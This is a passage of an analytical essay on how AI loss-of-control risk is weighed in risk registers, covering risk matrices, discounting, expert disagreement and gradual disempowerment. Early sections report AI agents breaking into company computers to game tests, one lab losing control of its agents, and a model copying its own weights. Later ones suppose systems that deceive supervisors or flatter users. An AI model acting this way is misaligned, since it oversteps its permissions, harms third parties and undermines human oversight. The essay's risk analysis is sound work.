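The break-ins are weaker evidence of propensity. An agent that attacks a company to learn how a test works is dangerous to that company, but it isn't trying to escape human control permanently. Its behaviour resembles what researchers call reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to score well. But a system that breaks into other people's computers for a trivial goal could do the same for a more harmful one. As for deployment, the companies themselves created the opportunity for the break-ins, in Anthropic's case by configuring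 its tests badly. Better test procedures could therefore prevent some incidents without any change to the models.

The agents did not show an ability to keep going once people tried to stop them. OpenAI temporarily lost the ability to direct its agents, whereas the outcome experts were asked about in the surveys is permanent. Contained incidents can be evidence about only some of the steps towards that outcome.

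How much the break-ins should change a person's estimate depends on what that person expected. Suppose someone put the chance of lasting loss of control at 5% before July. If they think such break-ins are twice as likely in a world heading for that outcome as in one that isn't, their estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If they expected careless testing to make break-ins equally likely in both worlds, it shouldn't change. The incidents could even lower the risk if they lead to better precautions. In the spring, some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel argued that early disasters would prompt protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

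Some well-known figures did become more alarmed. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano said in September that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). An Anthropic employee who leads one of its safety teams publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10%. Both work on AI safety, so their views are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks.

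More than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 34% preferred a slower global pace and 34% a faster one. The two surveys' questions differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the break-ins.

### Why not just switch it off?

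Some respondents in the Commission's foresight survey thought a loss of power would be manageable because people could switch off the machines. The events of July give this view some support, because the agents needed computers to run on and OpenAI could act against them once it knew what they had done.

But a switch only helps if people use it in time. In the engineering approach that Barrett and colleagues apply to AI, people can fail to act, act at the wrong moment, or stop too soon. If an AI system works too fast for its supervisors to react, as Wiener feared, they have to predict its behaviour, and they may predict badly. People may also detect a problem late. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until a week after the attack had ended, and agents that had set out to do lasting damage could have used that week to do it.

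People may also leave a system on when they know it is misbehaving, because they depend on it. Barrett and colleagues point out that a company may need the revenue, essential services may rely on the system, and managers who staked their reputation on it may be slow to admit a mistake. If an AI system that handled all of a country's card payments began to approve fraudulent transfers, turning it off would stop the fraud, but also most shopping. Officials would probably try smaller repairs first, while the fraud continued.

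In a case like this, people could still regain control if they accepted the consequences. That could become impossible if copies of the system were also running in places that nobody had found, though the evidence for this is weaker. The Safety Report describes a laboratory study in which a model copied to new servers what researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). In other tests, models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require of customers. These results predate the summer's agents, and being able to copy files is still far short of being able to survive a determined search. People could also release highly autonomous systems on purpose, as the *Singapore Consensus* warns, and whoever could shut them down might then refuse to do so.

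A more capable system might interfere with the switch. Barrett and colleagues suggest it could send its supervisors false information or treat their commands as an impostor's. They describe these as possible ways to lose control but don't estimate their likelihood.

Their worked example is also hypothetical. A national intelligence agency uses an AI agent to monitor chats and flag possible bomb threats. People start using new slang that the agent doesn't recognise, so it begins to miss real threats. The analysts get no warning, because a missed threat looks the same to them as no threat. If they eventually notice, they can still switch the agent off, and it doesn't resist. But they have to choose between a faulty monitor and none, because the colleagues who used to read the messages have moved to other jobs.

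Control can also weaken while nothing goes wrong. Barrett and colleagues draw on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that organisations often become complacent after a period without accidents. She also found that investigators then make matters worse by fixing only the fault that triggered the latest accident. OpenAI could close the gap that let its agents out without asking why it took a week to recognise them. If its managers conclude from the events of July that the switch works, they may see less need to watch the next test.

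## Why do unlikely risks fall down the list?

Unlikely risks fall down the list mainly because common scoring methods rate enormous disasters as barely worse than large ones. Some exercises also drop any risk below a minimum probability before scoring. Experts' estimates of the probability of a permanent loss of human control range from almost zero to over 50%, so where this risk ranks can depend on how an exercise treats small probabilities.

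Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. A 10% chance of 900 deaths is an expected loss of 90 deaths, although the actual toll would be either 900 or zero. The expected loss is an average over many risks of the same kind, which makes it useful to a government that faces hundreds of risks at once. Officials who lack exact figures often use a risk matrix instead, and typically multiply a risk's likelihood band by its impact band to get a score.

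### A matrix that gets the order wrong

Suppose a country uses these bands:

| Band | Likelihood | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.5% | 10 or fewer |
| 2 | 0.5% to 2% | 11 to 50 |
| 3 | 2% to 5% | 51 to 200 |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 201 to 1,000 |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 |

Risk A is a flood with a 10% chance of killing 900 people. Risk B is an AI system that nobody can stop, with a 0.1% chance of killing 10 million by disabling power and water supplies. A is in band 4 on both scales and scores 16. B is in band 1 for likelihood and band 5 for impact, and scores 5. A therefore ranks well above B in the matrix, although A's expected loss is 90 deaths and B's is 10,000.

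One cause is that the scores don't grow in proportion to likelihood or number of deaths. A is 100 times as likely as B, but its likelihood score is only four times as high. B would kill about 11,000 times as many people as A, but its impact score is only a quarter higher. The other cause is that the top impact band has no upper limit, so 1,001 deaths and the death of everyone on Earth both score 5.

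Either fault alone puts the two risks in the wrong order. If the country added more impact bands, each with an upper limit ten times the last, B would be in band 8 and score 8, still half of A's score. If it multiplied the real figures but counted every disaster with more than 1,000 deaths as 1,000, B's expected loss would be one death. The country could fix both faults by using the extra bands and adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them, which gives A 8 and B 9. Adding works better because the bands widen roughly by multiples, so their numbers act like logarithms, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

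With the original bands, a risk with a likelihood below 0.5% can score at most 5. A 30% chance of a minibus crash that kills three people also scores 5, although its expected loss is less than one death. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) calls this "range compression". Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

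Cox's harshest criticism is that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards that are less frequent the more severe they are, because it leads to worse decisions than chance would. Suppose a matrix rates hazards by their likelihood and by the share of a city's buildings they would destroy, with each side split into two bands at 50%, and the two percentages add up to 75 for every hazard. A hazard with a 40% chance of destroying 35% of the buildings is low on both sides, and its expected loss is 14% of the buildings. One with a 65% chance of destroying 10% is high on likelihood, so it gets a higher rating, but its expected loss is only 6.5%. In this set, every higher-rated hazard has a smaller expected loss than every lower-rated one, so choosing between them by tossing a coin would give better results.

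Real hazards don't follow such a neat rule, but many lists show a similar pattern. World war in the Canadian survey is one example.

Talbot (2018), who advises organisations on risk, defends matrices as a workshop aid because they keep participants on track and prompt discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. This is a good reason to use a matrix in a meeting, where everyone hears why a risk got its score, but a weaker reason to publish the ranking, because readers see the scores without the discussion. Cox doesn't call for abolishing matrices either, but wants their users to explain the judgments built into them.

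### Risks that never get a score

If the country lists only risks with at least a 1% chance, B is left out before anyone asks how many people it would kill. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) reports that it is not unusual for some US federal agencies to ignore risks below such a threshold. The Supreme Court has also allowed agencies to treat small and uncertain risks of disaster as zero in some circumstances.

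Whether a risk passes a threshold depends partly on how the organisers divide up the risks. Ten ways of losing control of AI, each with a 0.2% chance, would all miss a 1% threshold. If they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 2%, so a single combined entry would pass. A risk is also more likely to pass if the period is longer, since a 0.1% chance each year amounts to about 9.5% over a century.

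Organisers have a practical reason for a threshold, since nobody could read a list of every conceivable disaster. But they could base it on expected loss instead of probability. A minimum of, say, 50 expected deaths would keep the list short and include both A and B.

People may also fail to think of unlikely risks in the first place. In *Agent-Supported Foresight for AI Systemic Risks*, Fröhling, Giaconia and colleagues (2026) used the futures wheel, the same method as the Joint Research Centre. They had language models act as simulated participants and trace the consequences of four uses of AI, including a "griefbot" that imitates a dead person. They then asked 42 experts and 42 lay people to do the same. The experts came up with fewer risks than the models, and their risks were typically less systemic, meaning less likely to spread widely through society. But other experts who rated the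 results judged the human experts' risks more likely to occur. People may therefore overlook large, improbable harms, though the models may also have produced far-fetched ones.

### No past cases

Estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened is hard, because the absence of past cases rules out much less than it seems to. Suppose a disaster hasn't happened in 80 years. If its chance were one in a million each year, 80 years without it would be almost certain. But if its chance were 3.7% each year, there would still be a one in twenty chance of avoiding it for 80 years. We can't tell from the record alone whether a risk is negligible or more likely than not to happen within 20 years. The record is even less informative for AI, because today's systems are much more capable than those of most of that period.

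Weitzman (2009) explains in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that the more extreme an outcome is, the less people can learn about it from past observations. He contrasts climate change with asteroids. Astronomers know asteroids' orbits and how often large ones have struck Earth, so they can estimate the probability of a large impact fairly reliably even though none has happened in human history. No comparable record exists for a rapid injection of greenhouse gases on today's scale, or for machines that people can't stop.

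Societies can solve many shared problems by trial and error. A town that runs out of water one summer may ration it earlier the next. But societies can't learn this way when the first mistake leaves no chance to try again. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, considers this the best argument for taking precautions early.

An exercise that requires evidence from past cases will therefore leave out loss of human control or give it a low likelihood. Participants may do the same without being asked, since "it has never happened" sounds like evidence that it is unlikely.

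### When people ignore rare dangers and when they exaggerate them

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. Yudkowsky (2008) illustrates it by asking whether a random English word is more likely to begin with R or to have R as its third letter. People tend to guess the first because words that begin with R are easier to think of, but R is more common as the third letter.

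Wiener argues that the same habit makes people neglect rare catastrophes, because no examples come to mind. He calls this the "unavailability heuristic". He also describes "mass numbing", in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. If ten million deaths feel only slightly worse to a respondent than a thousand, the respondent's intuition understates the difference in severity, as the matrix's top band does.

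However, *Assessing Risk in the Absence of Quantifiability* (Keller, 2016) cites a substantial literature showing that people overestimate rare but evocative risks and underestimate common ones. Sandman (2016), a risk communication specialist, also says that people exaggerate improbable disasters that provoke outrage.

These findings are compatible if people's reactions depend on how vividly they can picture a danger. Plane crashes are rare, but footage of past ones makes them easy to imagine, while an unfamiliar disease may worry hardly anyone before the first outbreak. Nobody has experienced a permanent loss of control over AI, but many people have seen one in films. A title such as "artificial intelligence runs wild" may bring those films to mind, while a dry description of officials gradually handing decisions to software probably won't. It is therefore hard to say whether the psychology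 of rare events moves this risk up or down the list overall.

Wiener expects experts to worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public usually worries more than experts about dangers that people have experienced. The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk was more worried than AI researchers, but it did not represent the public well.

Even well-founded warnings may have little effect. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models people who all contribute to a shared harm and receive advice from an expert whose claims they can't verify. The expert cares only about society's welfare, and so has a reason to exaggerate, because each contributor does more harm than is best for society. Contributors who understand this have a reason to discount the warning. Colo finds that they ignore it completely if there are many of them or if the damage is small. Warnings about advanced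 AI might have more effect than warnings about car exhaust, for example, because few companies build the most capable systems and the possible damage is great.

### Three rules for the same two risks

We can now use A and B to compare expected loss, the matrix, and severity alone, meaning the size of the harm whatever its probability.

| Rule | Risk A | Risk B | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
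| Expected loss | 90 deaths | 10,000 deaths | B |
| Matrix score | 16 | 5 | A |
| Severity alone | 900 deaths | 10 million deaths | B |

Expected loss and severity alone both rank B first here, but only because B is likely enough. If B's probability were below nine in a million, its expected loss would be smaller than A's, so A would rank first by expected loss. B would still rank first by severity alone, even at a probability of one in a trillion. Its matrix score would be 5 at all of these probabilities.

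### The case for severity alone

The Commission's survey asked about severity and scope but not likelihood. The strongest reason for leaving likelihood out is that nobody may know it. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King, whom Phillips-Robins quotes, believe that people mislead themselves when they assign probabilities to catastrophic pandemics or "our subjection to robots". They argue that people can "talk only in terms of stories" about such risks. The philosopher Jon Elster asks whether anyone would act on a political scientist's estimate of the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000.

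Some versions of the precautionary principle address this problem. The principle calls for action against extreme threats even when their probability is unknown. The strictest version, maximin, chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, so it needs no probabilities.

Weitzman's more mathematical argument concerns the assumption in ordinary cost-benefit analysis that extreme outcomes become unlikely quickly enough for an analyst to safely ignore them beyond some point. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a disaster with 1,000 deaths, and each disaster ten times worse is only a hundredth as likely. The expected deaths from these disasters are 10, 1, 0.1 and so on, and their total never reaches 12. If each disaster ten times worse is instead a fifth as likely, the expected deaths are 10, 20, 40 and so on, and most of the total comes from the worst disasters the analyst includes.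 A probability distribution whose extreme outcomes become unlikely this slowly has a "fat tail".

Weitzman argues that the tail is fat when people have to estimate a risk from limited data. They may have underestimated how widely outcomes vary, and this possibility makes extremes more likely than the data suggest. He also assumes, as economists commonly do, that losing a given amount of consumption hurts more the poorer people are, with no upper limit as consumption approaches zero. The expected value of protecting future consumption then becomes infinite, a result he calls the "dismal theorem".

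An analyst can get a finite answer by limiting how bad the outcome can be, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which nobody knows how to choose. Weitzman therefore argues that a small, imprecise probability is not a good reason to leave out the most extreme outcomes. He lists "runaway computer systems" among roughly half a dozen possible catastrophes that might be as bad as extreme climate change and might deserve their own analysis.

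Weitzman's argument works better against thresholds and capped bands than for ranking risks by severity alone, because he still uses probabilities to compare catastrophes. He worried more about extreme climate change than a giant asteroid because he thought it roughly 10,000 times as likely over the next two centuries. He also considered runaway computers and the other dangers less critical than climate change, though he admitted this judgment might be "little more than raw intuition". In a follow-up, Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was much more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular model.

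### The case against

William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, thinks the dismal theorem needs very strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010), he imagines a killer asteroid that could be deflected for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumptions, society should pay even if the chance of impact were one divided by a number with a million zeros. Nordhaus thinks societies tolerate tiny chances of ruin when prevention is extremely expensive. The theorem's infinite result disappears if extinction is extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

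Nordhaus also shows that a fat tail alone doesn't make the value of protecting consumption infinite. The value also depends on how quickly extreme losses become more painful compared with how quickly they become unlikely. In a simplified version of the model, he uses an exponent *k* for how quickly losses become unlikely, which is lower for fatter tails, and a number *α* for people's aversion to risk. The value becomes infinite only if *α* is at least *k* + 1. Using data on falls in economic output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, Nordhaus considered a *k* of 3 reasonable. *α* would then have to be at least 4, which he thought higher than people normally show.

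The evidence for *k* is weaker for extreme losses, which matter most. When Nordhaus looked only at falls in output of more than 70%, his estimate was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. His data on countries' economies since 1950 include no collapse of civilisation, so they can't show how likely one is. His objection to infinite losses is stronger than his evidence that the tail is thin enough.

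Ranking risks by severity alone also allows any imagined scenario that ends in extinction to reach the top of the list, however unlikely it is. Some respondents in the Commission's survey suggested aliens as a missing risk. An invasion that killed everyone would rank above poverty, even if there were no reason to expect one. So would an accident that physicists once discussed, in which there was a tiny chance that a particle accelerator would create a "strangelet", a piece of exotic matter that would collapse the Earth into a very dense sphere.

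If budgets follow the ranking, spending more on one risk leaves less for others. Phillips-Robins compares a programme against air pollution, which would very probably save a few thousand lives in five years, with research that has a small, uncertain chance of preventing extinction. Ranking by severity alone always favours the research. Ranking by expected loss often does too, because the value of preventing extinction is so large. The legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion or more, so reducing its chance by one in a million would be worth at least $600 million. But expected loss takes probability into account, so a critic can question whether one in a million is too high.

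Maximin is hardly more helpful for making decisions. Phillips-Robins describes a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of posing a serious long-term danger that trials have missed. Maximin would rule out the drug. Often every option carries a catastrophic risk. AI might destroy humanity, or it might help cure diseases that would otherwise kill millions, so both building it and banning it have a terrible worst case. Wiener also warns that precautions against one catastrophe can increase the risk of another.

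Phillips-Robins also rejects the claim that catastrophes have no probabilities. A government that does nothing about a risk is acting as if the chance were too low to justify acting. He argues that it is better to state that judgment as a number so that others can question it. This doesn't fully answer Elster, because a stated number can still be close to worthless. But it does show that the decision still depends on probabilities when they are left out.

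A first search shouldn't exclude a disaster merely because it seems unlikely, so severity alone is a reasonable way to decide which risks deserve a closer look, though it is a poor way to decide how to spend money.

### Ranking a risk when experts disagree

For some risks, experts' probabilities are orders of magnitude apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of people who disagreed about AI, the two groups put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average of these figures is about 10%, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. A list that gave only one of these averages would hide the disagreement.

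Reporting the range and testing whether the risk's rank stays the same across it is more informative. Nordhaus describes a similar test for building codes near an earthquake fault. Planners first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1% chance each year, and perhaps conclude that nobody should build within 100 metres of the fault. They then include rarer earthquakes, lowering the cut-off to 0.1%, then 0.01% and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can stop arguing about the rarest earthquakes. If it grows to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, their decision depends on probabilities they barely know.

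The same can be done with a ranking. If experts put B's chance between 0.01% and 1%, its expected loss is between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths. B stays ahead of A across that range, so the experts' hundredfold disagreement doesn't affect the order. If their lowest estimate is instead one in a million, the expected loss at that end is only 10 deaths and A comes first. An accurate list would then mark the order of A and B as unknown and note that B comes first only if its chance is above nine in a million. Researchers could then see which disagreement is worth resolving.

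The result of the test also depends on the scoring rule. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.12% and 20% were two groups' estimates of B's probability. B's expected loss would be 12,000 deaths with the low estimate and 2 million with the high one, both well above A's 90. On the matrix, B would score 5 with the low estimate and 20 with the high one, while A scores 16. A panel using the matrix would conclude that the ranking depends on which group is right, whereas a panel using expected loss could put B first without deciding between them.

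Analysts need to give a range for the harm as well as the probability, especially for loss of human control. Some versions would kill millions, while in others everyone survives but can no longer change course. If analysts count only deaths, the second kind has an expected loss of zero, however likely it is. Phillips-Robins recommends that officials who rely on tiny probabilities of enormous harm also give a plausible argument in words. For a loss of control that kills nobody, officials would have to explain what people lose and why it matters.

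## Why do slow risks fall down the list?

The Joint Research Centre observes in *Risks on the Horizon* that decision makers who are short of resources and busy with urgent matters often concentrate on current or very near risks. That leaves them little capacity for slow risks, whose harm builds up over years without a clear starting event. Gradual loss of human control, in which people hand many small decisions to machines, would be one such risk.

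A shortage of time and money can explain why governments do little about slow risks, but not why surveys also rank them low, since a respondent can score a distant danger as quickly as a near one. The rest of the explanation is how foresight exercises measure risk and how departments, voters and economists treat the future.

### A town whose wells are running dry

Suppose a town gets its water from wells. The groundwater stands 25 metres above the bottom of the wells and drops by half a metre a year, so the wells will run dry in 50 years. Every two years, an official assesses the town's risks for the following two years. In the first 24 assessments, the official will correctly find almost no chance of the wells running dry. The official will first find the danger in the 25th, when the town has two years left to find other water.

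Looking further ahead gives more warning. In the World Economic Forum's survey, AI ranked 30th among risks over two years but 5th over ten. But even looking ten years ahead, the town's official would find nothing wrong for the first 40 years.

The decline in groundwater also has no triggering event. A flood starts on a particular day and the mayor has to respond, but groundwater never drops enough in one day to make anyone call a meeting. Chin likewise finds no single defining event in gradual loss of control.

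People may not notice how far the water has dropped. In 1995, the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline". Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured losses from there. Similarly, an engineer who joins the waterworks in year 20 will have seen the water drop by 5 metres by year 30, although it has dropped by 15 metres since the decline began.

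Responsibility is often split too. The waterworks deals with leaking pipes, the agriculture department with irrigation and the planning office with new houses. Each may reasonably conclude that its share of the problem is small. The Joint Research Centre similarly complains that decision makers look at increasingly connected crises separately.

A mayor who sends water tankers during a shortage has more to show voters than one who prevented a shortage by installing water meters 20 years earlier. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra report that voters in US presidential elections rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage. Voters at least see natural disasters now and then and are reminded why preparation matters, so politicians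 presumably get even less credit for preventing slow risks.

### What discounting does to distant harm

Economists usually discount future costs and benefits, counting them for less the later they occur. The UK Treasury has long used a basic rate of 3.5% a year for public projects. At that rate, harm in 50 years counts for about 18% of the same harm today. If the dry wells would cost the town £100 million in 50 years, the loss counts as about £18 million now, so a £20 million programme to prevent it looks like a waste of money.

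Ten years later, the same loss counts as £25 million and the programme is worth paying for. Waiting until then is sensible if the programme will still work and cost the same. If the programme only works when the town starts early, the calculation should compare acting now with never being able to act.

Discounting also makes permanent harm look only slightly worse than harm that lasts a few generations. Suppose a loss begins in 50 years and then recurs every year forever. At a discount rate of 3.5%, the total counts for about as much as five years of the same loss today. If the loss recurred for only 60 years, it would still count for 87% as much as the permanent one. In the Commission's survey, loss of human power reached the top category largely because respondents expected it to affect all or almost all generations. An economist using this rate would give that permanence little weight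 beyond the first two or three generations affected.

The Treasury's method reduces the problem a little by lowering the rate to 3% after 30 years, which raises the weight of a harm in 50 years from 18% to about 20%. More importantly, the rate may not suit this risk. About two of the 3.5 percentage points reflect an expectation that future people will be richer, so that a given sum matters less to them. If AI left most people poorer, that reason would disappear, and at the remaining 1.5% the same harm would count for almost half as much as one today.

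Still, formal discounting is probably not the main reason why gradual loss of control ranks low. Over 50 years it shrinks a harm less than sixfold, while the two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study of disagreement gave probabilities of an AI catastrophe that differed by a factor of more than 160. Most foresight surveys also don't discount explicitly. Respondents may do so without noticing, because people systematically undervalue distant outcomes, according to research cited by Fröhling and colleagues. People also think more abstractly about distant things, and so tend to leave out how one effect leads to another.

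### Cassandras and creeping crises

Researchers have invented several terms for dangers that people know about and neglect. Andreas Klinke and Ortwin Renn (2002) sorted risks into six classes with names from Greek mythology. Risks in their "Cassandra" class, named after the prophet whom nobody believed, are highly probable and highly damaging, but the damage comes so long after the cause that few people feel alarmed. Climate change is their best-known example. The town's wells would fit too, because anyone can measure the water level and work out when they will run dry.

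Gradual loss of control resembles a Cassandra risk in its delay, but its probability is not known. It may belong instead in the class that Klinke and Renn call "Pandora's box", for risks whose effects are widespread, persistent and hard to reverse but whose probability and size are uncertain. The choice of class affects the remedy, because they recommended precaution for Pandora risks but emphasised public discussion for Cassandra risks, to build awareness of facts that are already reasonably clear.

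In 2013, the Swiss-based International Risk Governance Council published guidance on slow-developing risks that could be catastrophic. One of its concerns was that slow change can push a system past a threshold, after which it changes abruptly. For example, a lake can absorb fertiliser from nearby farms for years and then fill with algae in a single summer. Chin's version of gradual loss of control follows this pattern.

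Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard (2020) use the term "creeping crisis" for a threat to widely shared values or life-sustaining systems that develops over time, shows early signs, receives varying attention and gets an inadequate response from the authorities. Gradual loss of control could meet this definition. But the definition doesn't help much in deciding whether to worry, because whether a response is inadequate depends on how serious the threat is, which is what people disagree about.

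### How people might gradually lose control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument that gradual loss of control could be an existential risk. It starts from the question of why economies, cultures and states serve people even moderately well today. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. The other is that these systems can't run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason matters more, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

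For over a century, about 60% of US economic output has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Companies make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because companies need their work. If AI can do nearly all of that work, companies that insist on close human oversight may lose out to those that don't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that at an earlier stage, people working with AI assistants could outcompete people working alone, even if the results reflect human values less well.

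The change could start before AI is good enough to do the work. A student who expects AI to do accounting won't train as an accountant, which leaves fewer accountants and makes automation more necessary. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues reproduce, wages first grow and then collapse before automation is complete, so anyone watching wages for a warning would see none at first.

In "relative disempowerment", people stay prosperous, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but make a shrinking share of economic decisions. In "absolute disempowerment", people struggle to afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses can outbid them.

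Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An ideology that destroyed the communities that believed in it would eventually run out of believers, which limited how harmful ideologies could become. AI systems that create and spread ideas without people would weaken this limit. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point for the loss of human control, because it is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume a single entry point, since they think changes in any of these systems can cause changes in the others.

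Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as soldiers, so they have a reason to educate people and listen to them. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar if most tax revenue comes from AI. Automated forces might also fire on a crowd when human police officers could refuse. Elections could continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to propose laws, write them and explain what they mean.

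Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one system to repair another shifts the burden. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for example, citizens would get their purchasing power back, but they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how the loss of human control could become irreversible within an institution. Officials bypass human judgment because it is slow and expensive. People then get less practice at judging, which makes it more reasonable to bypass them next time, until nobody is competent to object. The paper calls short-sighted policy the main mechanism of gradual disempowerment. If so, the short-sightedness that pushes this risk down official lists would also help to cause it. But "main" is probably too strong, because a far-sighted company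 would still face competitors that automate faster.

### When would a risk register record it?

According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people who survive are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. The first condition can come about through many ordinary decisions. The second concerns what people could still do if they tried, so it may be impossible to observe until somebody tries. A register that lists events would record very little of this:

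| Step | What people would notice | Would the register record an event? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies replace staff with AI | Fewer jobs, often with higher output | Only if unemployment rose suddenly |
| AI produces most news and entertainment | More content to suit each person's taste | Perhaps a disinformation campaign, but not the change itself |
| The state earns more from taxing AI companies than from taxing workers | Healthy public finances | No |
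| Officials and judges rely on AI to write and interpret laws | Faster decisions | Only if the system failed or caused a scandal |
| People protest against automation | Strikes or riots | Yes, as public disorder |
| People can no longer reverse the change | Nothing, until they try | No |

The protests would be the clearest entry on the list. An official who wanted to reduce that risk might buy better riot control systems, which would make the underlying problem worse if AI ran them.

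Some governments keep separate lists of chronic risks, which don't have to be events. Tracking these risks requires indicators, and Kulveit and colleagues propose several, including the share of output that goes to AI, the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI and the complexity of legislation. Suppose labour's share of output fell from 60% by two percentage points a year. A two-year assessment would show a four-point drop, which might look like an ordinary fluctuation, but after 20 years the share would be 20%. Officials could agree in advance to review their policies if labour's share fell below 50%, which would happen after five years.

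Nobody knows where the threshold should be, however, and Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question. Labour's share could also fall for harmless reasons. If every citizen owned a substantial stake in the companies that used the AI, people might work less and still decide what the economy produces.

### Would everyone lose power?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, is the fullest reply to the argument. It argues that if people stop earning wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. These owners could have AI invest for them, and their spending would still influence which ideas and entertainment succeed. The likely result is that power stays with humans, though a few people hold most of it.

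Kulveit answered in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that property rights exist only as long as a state enforces them, so owners would depend on the state continuing to serve them. He also objected that culture largely shapes what consumers want, so whoever produces most of it also influences demand. The essay's author countered that people would own the AI systems that produce the culture.

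The commenters also disagreed about whether people in charge can lose power without noticing. Kulveit pointed out that British officials still do many things in the king's name, although the king no longer decides them. Another commenter replied that kings didn't lose their power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded and James II was overthrown, all events that a register of risks to the monarchy would have recorded.

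The history of kings supports only part of Kulveit's case. Kings can keep their formal authority after losing real power, but the transfer of power involved open conflict between people who knew what was at stake. The commenter thought the closest equivalent would be AI systems seizing some countries by force and the others giving in, which would be a sudden loss of control.

A further objection is that aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its users want, would warn people in time. The few dozen people who lead the major powers and AI companies could ask it where things were heading and agree to change course. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* gives a rough guess that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, disagrees. In an interview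 published by Wilbin, he argues that competition and other social forces could take control away from people even if every AI system did exactly what it was told.

The best reply to the objection is that what users want may not be good for them. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one commenter notes that a person may want to avoid conflict, keep cherished beliefs or not think too hard about a subject. An AI could respect those wishes and still leave the user worse off. An assistant that flatters its customers might also sell better than one that tells them they are giving up too much.

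This makes universal disempowerment conceivable, but the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe still seems more likely to concentrate power. Their mechanisms explain well why workers and ordinary citizens would lose influence, but less well why owners and rulers would, since these people have the strongest reasons to watch for the danger and the most means to stop it.

### Would people let it happen?

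In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers, with one harmful change reinforcing the next and meeting little resistance. Past reactions to new technology suggest that people would resist. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, smashed machines in 1811–12, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Screenwriters have already gone on strike over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

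Jedlička also doubts the process would be the same everywhere. The European Union has stronger traditions of worker protection than the United States, and China's government has tighter control over companies. Each could hand over decisions at its own speed or reverse course after a crisis. The biggest disruptions might come before the most advanced AI arrives, because people expect it and fight over it.

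These points make a smooth, worldwide decline less plausible, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Jedlička concedes that the early machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped police to make protest harder. Countries that hold back might also fall behind economically, which would pressure them to follow the others.

Some people wouldn't want to resist losing control. Matthew Barnett, commenting on Kulveit's post about the paper, suggests that gradual and peaceful disempowerment could be good. The aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution, and few people regret it. The comparison casts doubt on the idea that ownership protects people's power, because the landed aristocracy owned a great deal and lost power anyway. It is also less reassuring than it seems, because aristocrats lost power to other people,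 under governments that still needed human workers and soldiers.

### Is there time to correct course?

A slow risk may deserve its low rank if people can deal with it later. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that by the time an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup is obvious, it may be too late, whereas gradual disempowerment would become easier to understand as it unfolded, and more capable AI could then help to solve it. It would therefore make sense to work on the sudden dangers first.

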